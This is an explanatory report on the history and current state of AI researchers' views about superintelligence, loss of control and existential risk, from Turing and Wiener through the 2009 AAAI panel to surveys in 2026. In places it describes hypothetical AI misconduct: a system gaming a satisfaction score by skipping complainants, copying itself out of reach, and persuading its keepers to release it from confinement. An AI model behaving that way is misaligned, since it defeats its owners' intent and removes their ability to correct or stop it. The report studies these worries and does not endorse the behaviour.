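# What AI researchers think about the long-term effects of advanced AI and superintelligence

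## The question and the ways researchers' views are known

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines that can do what human minds do. Success would affect work, science, war and government, and computer scientists have disagreed about the results for about as long as the field has existed. This report covers what different researchers think AI as capable as people, or more capable, would do to society over decades.

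For most of that time the question had little bearing on anyone's daily work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then design better ones still, was an abstract, futuristic idea "until recently", but that AI companies are now starting to pursue it.

Researchers have taken four broad positions. Some hold that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and do irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Others think this fear is unfounded or much too early. Other critics argue that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Many researchers expect very large long-term benefits. One person can hold more than one of these views. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose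 models, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that AI could bring a "dramatically better future" and also that its development might outrun human control.

### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Unlike a chess program, an AGI could keep a firm's accounts and translate its contracts. Definitions vary widely. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and used the term only for systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That definition is much stricter, so a respondent who thinks AGI is far off under it may think AGI is close under a looser one.

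Since 2016, the research organisation AI Impacts has repeatedly run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The survey uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A robot that cleaned hotel rooms perfectly but cost ten times a cleaner's wage would not meet this definition.

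Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in almost every kind of thinking. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses nearly the same definition. Chess programs already beat every human champion, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in law, engineering and persuasion. Some researchers expect recursive self-improvement to produce such a system quickly. They call this runaway growth in capability an intelligence explosion.

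Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI system to raise the shop's customer satisfaction score, and the system stops sending the questionnaire to customers who complained. The score goes up, but the owner is no better off. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish this kind of failure from misuse, in which the system does what a malicious user wants. They also describe a third source of risk, in which AI gradually changes institutions for the worse without any bad actor or faulty system.

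Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The shop owner in the example can still switch the system off. If the system had copied itself to computers the owner could not find, switching off the original would not stop the copies.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Its permanence sets it apart from other disasters. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered. Grey and Segerie class such events as catastrophic and reserve "existential" for losses that nobody could repair. A world dictatorship that no one could remove would count as existential under their definition, even if it killed few people.

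P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Unlike a forecaster's 30% chance of rain, it can't be checked against hundreds of past days. Field notes that prominent researchers' estimates range from Yann LeCun's effectively zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. The figures also do not always refer to the same event. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, while ESPAI has included a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expects people to live on in comfort under machines they cannot overrule would give the second outcome a much higher probability than the first.

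### How long the long term is

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a panel of leading researchers to study the long-term influence of AI on society. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), looked ahead over "the next several decades" and remarked that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the origins of a century-long project to that one-year panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk given about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no great urgency, and said that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

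Predicted timelines then shortened quickly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a takeover by AIs possible within six to twelve months.

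These forecasts come from people who study the subject full time and worry about it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) attributes the expectation of imminent superintelligence to "many people" in AI, AI safety and two closely related intellectual movements, not to the field as a whole, and Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain. Still, part of the research community that once expected superintelligence in their grandchildren's lifetimes now expects it within the next few years.

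The phrase "long-term" was already unclear. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used it variously to describe how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects fall, how uncertain those effects are, and how extreme they are. AI is often long-term in some of these senses but not others. Discriminatory hiring software already exists, but the inequality it deepens could last for generations. A superintelligence built in 2027 would be near in time, but its effects would be highly uncertain and extreme. It therefore helps to separate the question of when very capable AI will arrive from that of how long its effects will last. A researcher can hold any of the four positions on how long the effects will last, whether they expect such AI soon or in the distant future.

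### Who counts as an AI researcher

Academic authors are the largest group in most surveys. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Academic authors include people who invent new learning methods, scientists in other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI's effects.

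Researchers at frontier companies are a smaller group, and they see new models before the public does. They are also paid, often partly in shares, by the companies that sell those models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts five frontier companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Safety specialists work on keeping advanced AI aligned and under control. Many chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious, so their concern partly reflects who enters the field. Ethicists, among them philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, have more often studied problems such as biased algorithms, privacy and accountability. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe open hostility between people who work on present problems and people who work on advanced AI. Those working on present problems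 call concerns about advanced AI overblown and a distraction, and some who work on advanced AI reply that its problems far outweigh all others.

The groups overlap. Neel Nanda, for example, does safety research and works for a frontier company. He told an interviewer that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

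Field's 2025 survey shows how much the choice of group matters. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, though its direction is what one would expect from the way people enter the field.

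Company staff and academics also disagree, and Field and colleagues asked them why. Everyone they interviewed at a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one doctoral student said that anybody who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants at the companies acknowledged that "deep believers" tend to leave universities to join them. More sceptical interviewees added that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Neither group is therefore a neutral standard for judging the other.

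The word "expert" can also include people outside the field. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey on the future of AI whose 350 respondents were, according to CFR, experts in foreign policy. Their views on how governments will respond may be useful, but they are not evidence of what people who build AI believe. A claim that "experts" fear or dismiss superintelligence therefore means little unless the group is identified.

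### Five kinds of evidence

**Expert panels** bring a small number of researchers together to discuss a question in depth. The members of the AAAI panel conferred by email and telephone for months before meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Panels can produce considered judgments, with reasons, that carry a professional body's authority, but they cannot show how many other researchers agree. Their findings can also depend on who chooses the members and who writes the summary. Horvitz and Selman described the AAAI panel as "overall skeptical" of radical forecasts and mentioned that "some panelists" wanted more work on the idea of an intelligence explosion, but did not say how many.

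**Signed statements** show how many people publicly endorse a view. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures show that some of the most prominent people in the field are concerned about extinction. They don't show how likely the signatories think it is, or how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

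Unlike a list of signatories, a poll also counts the people who disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when pollsters put the same sentence to other groups, 70% of US voters agreed with it in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. A signature also doesn't show why someone signed. In comments attached to *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines wrote that he wanted common knowledge that coordination might be needed, while Laura Weidinger objected to a race without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest.

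**Surveys** can estimate how common a view is if enough people answer. Müller and Bostrom (2025) carried out the study *Future progress in artificial intelligence* before 2014. In a letter to the hundred most cited people in the field, they warned that their questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied. Later surveys have fallen far short of that. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and had a response rate of 7.6%, and Field's response rate was 10%. If people with strong opinions about AI risk are more or less likely to answer than others, the results will be biased, and the answers alone can't show in which direction.

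The wording of the questions matters as much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to ESPAI after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk view for granted. In that survey, half the respondents put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them, 3% named existential risk. Both results could be true of the same people, since a person may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by O'Donovan's team, says such answers are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risk now and claims no predictive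 power for them.

**Interviews** are the best source on why researchers hold their views. Field and colleagues spoke with each participant for 40 to 60 minutes and often asked what evidence would change their mind, which is hard to do with a multiple-choice survey. But only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited agreed to take part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. So the finding that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers would.

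**Individual testimony**, in essays, talks and newspaper interviews, allows the most detail. A named researcher can set out a whole argument, draw on experience inside a company, and answer for the claim later if it proves wrong. But testimony doesn't show how many colleagues agree, and a newspaper could quote AI researchers with views as different as Yampolskiy's and LeCun's. The press also doesn't choose whom to quote at random, and O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate.

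## Early warnings and early doubts, 1950 to 2007

The evidence for the field's first decades is mostly individual testimony in a radio talk, some articles and a few books. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed counting a machine as thinking if it could answer typed questions much as a person would. The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that most scientists then denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. A cliché at computing conferences was that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to, "except when it goes wrong".

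### Turing's radio talk

In 1951 Turing spoke on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He argued that such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have destroyed their machines out of the same fear.

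Turing gave reasons why machines might come to think better than people, but he did not explain how this would give them power over the people who control their buildings and electricity. The AI researcher Wilks (2019) quotes another of Turing's talks from 1951, in which Turing mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep machines subservient. It is also hard to tell how seriously Turing meant his forecast, because in the same passage he teased intellectuals who would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs.

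### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes how people could lose control of a machine even if it is no smarter than they are.

Wiener argued that a machine that learns can find strategies its designer did not foresee, and that it acts faster than anyone can work out what it is doing. People control machines by feedback, so an off switch helps only someone who knows in time that something is going wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because he cannot sense his body's position. If the purpose given to the machine is mistaken, the machine may have acted on it before anyone notices.

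Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also described a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and still destroy the country. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they "really desire" and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

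As evidence that machines could surpass their makers, Wiener cited a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

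Samuel's reply is a good answer to one part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". But a machine, unlike a slave, need not have interests of its own before anyone gives it an order.

The bottle factory is different because it has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions could also be the source of the trouble, since a program told to maximise output may derive the aim of buying all the glass it can get. Michie (1973) wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that Samuel's own program came to play far better than he did, and so helped to discredit the doctrine that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. Samuel could fairly say that he had put in the learning procedure,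 but Wiener's worry was about foresight, and Samuel had not foreseen the program's moves.

Wiener's argument also has a weak point, because it depends on people being unable to interfere, and a factory owner can always walk into the warehouse and intervene. For decades, people could stop nearly all computers this easily. Looking back, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later writing showed "an almost paranoid obsession" and called the fears "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable judgment on the machines of 1981, but it doesn't settle what would happen with machines that people could not stop in time. Wiener himself put much of the blame on people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

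### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, turned talks from 1962 and 1963 into a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for an intelligence explosion takes only a few sentences. He left the fourth premise in the list below unstated, and "disputed" marks the premises that later critics attack.

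1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (Disputed)
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each new machine could do the same again, without the gains shrinking to nothing or taking too long. (Disputed)
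5. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. (This follows from 1 to 4.)
6. The machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. (Disputed)

**Conclusion:** the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The third step is sounder than it may look, because people designed the first machine and a better designer should be able to improve on it.

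Good had only a sketch for the first premise. In 1962 he had suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to build one with the latent intelligence of a baby. A little more money would produce "the baby Newton". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

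Good also saw difficulties with the fourth premise. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He answered that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Yet in a footnote to the same essay he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would be impossible to organise, just as some firms and countries are too large to run well. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

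Good's sixth premise requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", according to the full text in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post on the paper. People would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, whose obedience was in doubt. They often omit this condition when they repeat the argument. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* gives the passage without it, which makes the claim unconditional. In 1959, Good had already told an IBM audience that the outcome could be utopia or extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be "extinction".

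### Michie's poll

In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Donald Michie, who ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, had invited them. Powell found in the archives that Michie gave them a questionnaire to fill in on the first day and again on the last (*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, 2023). He asked when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Michie then gave the survey to a larger group and published the results in *Nature*.

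Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field took part. Most thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Of those who answered the question on takeover, about half called the risk "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". The published graph of answers on timing shows a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

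These data are thin because Michie did not report how he chose the 67 people, what he meant by a takeover, or how many of them answered the takeover question. "About half" could therefore mean 33 people or far fewer. Even so, close to half of those who answered did not dismiss the risk, at a time when few of them expected human-level machines within 20 years.

The ten at Serbelloni listed dangers that would be familiar today, including "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and "international cut-throat competition". In *Nature*, Michie mentioned audits of computer programs as one countermeasure. But in the joint conclusion they signed, the group made no commitments and asked for more time.

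John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, made the case for waiting in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1973). He expected that machines would eventually do any intellectual task people can do, and do it faster. He thought people could keep them from getting out of hand if they wanted to, because nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in a war. People could still build one by mistake, which was Wiener's concern. McCarthy's better reason for waiting was that methods of control should come from an understanding of how intelligence works, which nobody had in 1973.

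### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computing at MIT, worried more that people would hand decisions over to machines than that machines would seize them. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. He was appalled when some psychiatrists proposed treating patients with similar programs.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum separated deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes the judgment of someone who has lived a human life. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict in a court case, but he argued that courts should not use one to judge cases because it would reach its verdicts on grounds that no human being should accept. He also opposed projects whose side effects were irreversible and hard to foresee,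 such as automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it easier to listen in on telephone calls.

Weizenbaum's objection does not rest on a forecast, so slow progress in AI could not refute it. But if a tired judge would convict a defendant whom a carefully designed program would acquit, the defendant has good reason to prefer the program. Weizenbaum has to hold that being judged by another human is worth some wrong verdicts, and many people would disagree.

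Weizenbaum's colleagues reacted badly to the book, partly because he mocked them in it as the "artificial intelligentsia". Michie wrote that a scientist who believed in reason and the growth of knowledge would "react against Weizenbaum's demagogy". Powell thinks the two men agreed more than this suggests, since both worried about programs that nobody could understand. The psychologist Richard Gregory, Michie's former colleague, had already argued in 1971 that the consequences of a machine judge were moral and could not be put into numbers.

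### Broken forecasts, lost funding and Vinge's singularity

By then the field had a record of bad forecasts. Good had guessed in 1962 that his machines would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before the end of the century. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". Some forecasts held up. Wiener's friends had expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and a program called Belle earned the title of master in 1983, though it could only play chess.

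Governments noticed the failures. In a 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill recommended moving money from "building robots" to biomedical and industrial uses. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) recalled the "AI winter" that followed for researchers who stayed in Britain. A second collapse came in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers failed and American agencies cut their support.

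Researchers defending grants in those years had good reason to keep quiet about superintelligence. Warning of it implied that the field would soon succeed, a promise that had already embarrassed it, and gave funders another reason to stop their support. Powell sees signs of this pressure even before the Lighthill report appeared. In April 1971 Michie planned a conference entirely about threats, but by its end in June 1972 the group was listing benefits as well. Powell suggests only that the coming report might have influenced Michie. Researchers who had spent years getting a robot to stack rings on pegs also did not expect machines to overtake people soon. Hardly anyone polled researchers on these questions again until 2006, so we don't know how many kept quiet out of caution rather than disbelief that superintelligence was near.

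In March 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which the old models of human affairs stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

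Vinge quoted Good's argument and rejected its last condition. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confining it would fail, because a mind that thought far faster than its keepers would persuade them to release it. He also did not expect governments to stop anyone from building such a machine, since every advance in automation gives a competitive advantage and a ban would only let someone else build one first.

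*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion, but Vinge's idea was broader. He thought superhuman intelligence might also come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. His dates relied on the steady growth of computing power, and like Good, he had no design for a superhuman intelligence. The thirty years ended in 2023 without one, though his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

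Before 2008 most of the audience for the idea was outside university computer science. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humans, while Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 about machines that copy themselves. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later worked to reduce the risk from an intelligence explosion.

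## The 2008–2009 AAAI panel and later assessments by professional bodies

In 2008 the field's professional society, AAAI, took up the question that Vinge, Joy and Yudkowsky had been raising. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel on long-term futures. He explained in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009) that AAAI would have had to make some kind of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was promising that ultrasmart machines would bring wealth and longer lives, and Singularity University had just begun teaching courses in Silicon Valley. Horvitz compared the mood to expectation of the Rapture.

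The terms of reference for Horvitz and Selman's panel covered the prospect of machines matching or surpassing human intelligence, the possible loss of human control, and whether researchers should adopt guidelines or build limits into autonomous systems. They also included plans for a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", wording that presents the issue as partly one of public anxiety.

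Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. David McAllester led a subgroup on the pace of progress and on control, which discussed the intelligence explosion. Milind Tambe's subgroup studied nearer-term disruptive advances, and David Waltz's studied ethics and law. Campbell (2009), in *Smart machines*, a report for New Scientist, counted ethical and legal scholars among the members. But Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that no member came from machine ethics, the small field that studies how to make machines act morally.

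The panel met in private at Asilomar on February 21 and 22, 2009. AAAI lists 19 of the 25 as attending. That July, six members joined the chairs to present the results at a conference in Pasadena, according to the programme entry for IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

### The comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman chose to meet at Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also chose it because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new way to move genetic material between organisms. The biologists had halted some experiments over fears of biohazards, and their meeting led to guidelines under which the work could continue. Horvitz and Selman hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been.

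They also wrote that the two situations differed sharply. The biologists had faced fast developments and an urgent decision, with a moratorium recently in force, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Nobody had halted any AI experiments, and the panel saw no reason to.

Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before the two sides become entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food. This advice would apply whether or not the danger was real.

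### What the interim report contained

Horvitz and Selman wrote in an interim report in August 2009 that the panel felt "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI and expected large benefits in health care, transport, education, commerce, information search and scientific discovery.

The subgroup on control reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, including Good's 1965 argument. It also looked at research on rules to govern the behaviour of autonomous systems, some of which resembles a formal version of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Its members thought that the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems. Overall, the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

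The panel nevertheless wanted more research on ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Verification means showing that a program will stay within certain limits in every situation, including those nobody has tried. For example, a hospital might want proof that an automated drug pump can never exceed a maximum dose, which a thousand successful trials would not provide.

The subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Yet the panelists who wanted more work on the intelligence explosion were asking for a better definition of it, so that technical work could then show how likely one was. If the probability still had to be worked out, the panel had little basis for advising colleagues to tell the public it was low. A doctor may reassure a patient about a headache before ordering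 a scan because she has seen thousands of headaches, but the panel had no earlier cases to go by.

The panel discussed nearer dangers more concretely. It worried that criminals or hostile governments would build malicious software that learned about a person over a long period and then acted in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attempt yet. Campbell described one example the panel considered, a virus that reads the messages and bank details on a smartphone and then impersonates its owner. "If we could do it, they could," said Mitchell, referring to organised crime.

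The third subgroup asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, for example in choosing a medical treatment or a weapon's target. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing. Horvitz had built a medical interviewing system of this kind. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician who saw it praised the idea and said, "I have no time for that." The panel recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

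### The missing reasons and the missing report

The panel wanted scientists to share the rationale for their comfort, but the interim report barely gives one. According to Campbell, most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, mainly because no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Thomas Dietterich added that much research aimed at systems good at one narrow task, and suggested that the singularity was perhaps "not the biggest of our worries".

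That was a fair reason for calm in 2009, but it applied only while nobody was working on such a project, and AI companies have since begun to. The members also all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, and the shortest would put it in 2029.

Even McAllester, who chaired the control subgroup, did not share the prevailing view. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, reported a conversation in which McAllester said that computers could outthink people within the next couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that recursive self-improvement would come later. Fortnow disagreed because he thought human reasoning goes beyond anything a machine can do. The interim report does not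 indicate that McAllester, who led the discussion of the intelligence explosion, expected one.

The panel's findings look less one-sided in Horvitz's slides from December 2016. He listed "differences" over the rise of superintelligence, along with research guidelines and the "relevance of containment". Containment had come up in 2009, when The New York Times reported Horvitz's remark that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory. The later wording could mean that the minority was larger than the interim report suggested, or that Horvitz summarised the same discussion differently after opinion had changed.

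A 2012 book reprinted Horvitz and Selman's report with two replies. In one, Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, attributed the panel's scepticism to disappointment. He thought that because AI had not had its breakthrough, researchers judged its future by the narrow systems they had. Arel wanted them to assume for the sake of argument that human-level machines would come, and ask how long people would have to influence what followed and how to keep the technology from hostile groups. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Arel identified work that the panel left undone, though he didn't show that it was wrong about how likely these scenarios were.

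Vinge, the other respondent, was more content than his earlier prediction of the end of the human era might suggest. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important and called it the best way to secure a good outcome.

The New York Times had expected a full report before the end of 2009. The final report was still outstanding in the 2012 reprint, and AAAI's page on the panel now has only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena. It seems no final report appeared.

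### Selman's explanation of the change

In slides on the intelligence explosion from about 2014, Selman recalled that the panel had regarded the warnings as alarmist and had noted that they came from outside AI. He said the mood had since changed, and attributed the change mainly to progress in machine perception.

For fifty years, researchers had built methods for planning, searching and reasoning that relied on some other system to perceive the machine's surroundings, and no system did this well. Selman said that Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove around "blind". Then deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on very many examples, let machines start to see and hear. The older methods could now work on real scenes, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale new to the field.

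The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed computers and datasets several orders of magnitude larger. Selman added that this advance "was not anticipated" and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This is a reason to trust the panel's forecast less, since leading researchers had failed to foresee the most important development of the next few years. It doesn't show that they were wrong about an intelligence explosion, and people who miss one advance may just as easily expect another that never comes.

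Selman still saw large gaps. He gave the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam" and asked whether machines could learn to tell which object was made of Styrofoam. Language models now routinely answer questions like this.

Selman also returned to the comparison with 1975. In 2009 he and Horvitz had said that the comparison failed because AI seemed less urgent than genetic engineering. He now added that AI was harder to contain. The biologists could contain their experiments physically and ban the riskiest ones. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed and had many other uses. He favoured building safeguards into the systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI modules that monitor a running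 system. The field had reached no consensus on what to do.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought one year had been too short, and in early 2014 he proposed a 100-year study to Stanford University, which accepted that June. A standing committee oversees the study and recruits a new panel every five years to assess AI's effects on people and society.

In his founding memo, Horvitz included loss of control among eighteen suggested topics. The 2009 panel had recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz asked whether they were possible, what paths might lead to them and what research would help. He wrote that studies might show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or guide efforts to prevent them, and that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". A few months later, in January 2015, many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for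 research to keep AI robust and beneficial.

Horvitz still expected the harm from delay to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced about AI, because patients were dying while useful medical systems sat in laboratories. He also worried that premature fear of machines taking control might slow or stop valuable research. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can reasonably consider delay the greater harm. But that judgment depends heavily on how unlikely catastrophe is, because society can still prevent further deaths from the lack of a diagnostic program, whereas nobody could reverse an existential catastrophe.

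Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, a member of the 2009 panel, chaired the first study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), became a standard citation for people who thought the fears were overblown. The 17 members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" because nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. They added that a race of superhuman robots was probably not possible.

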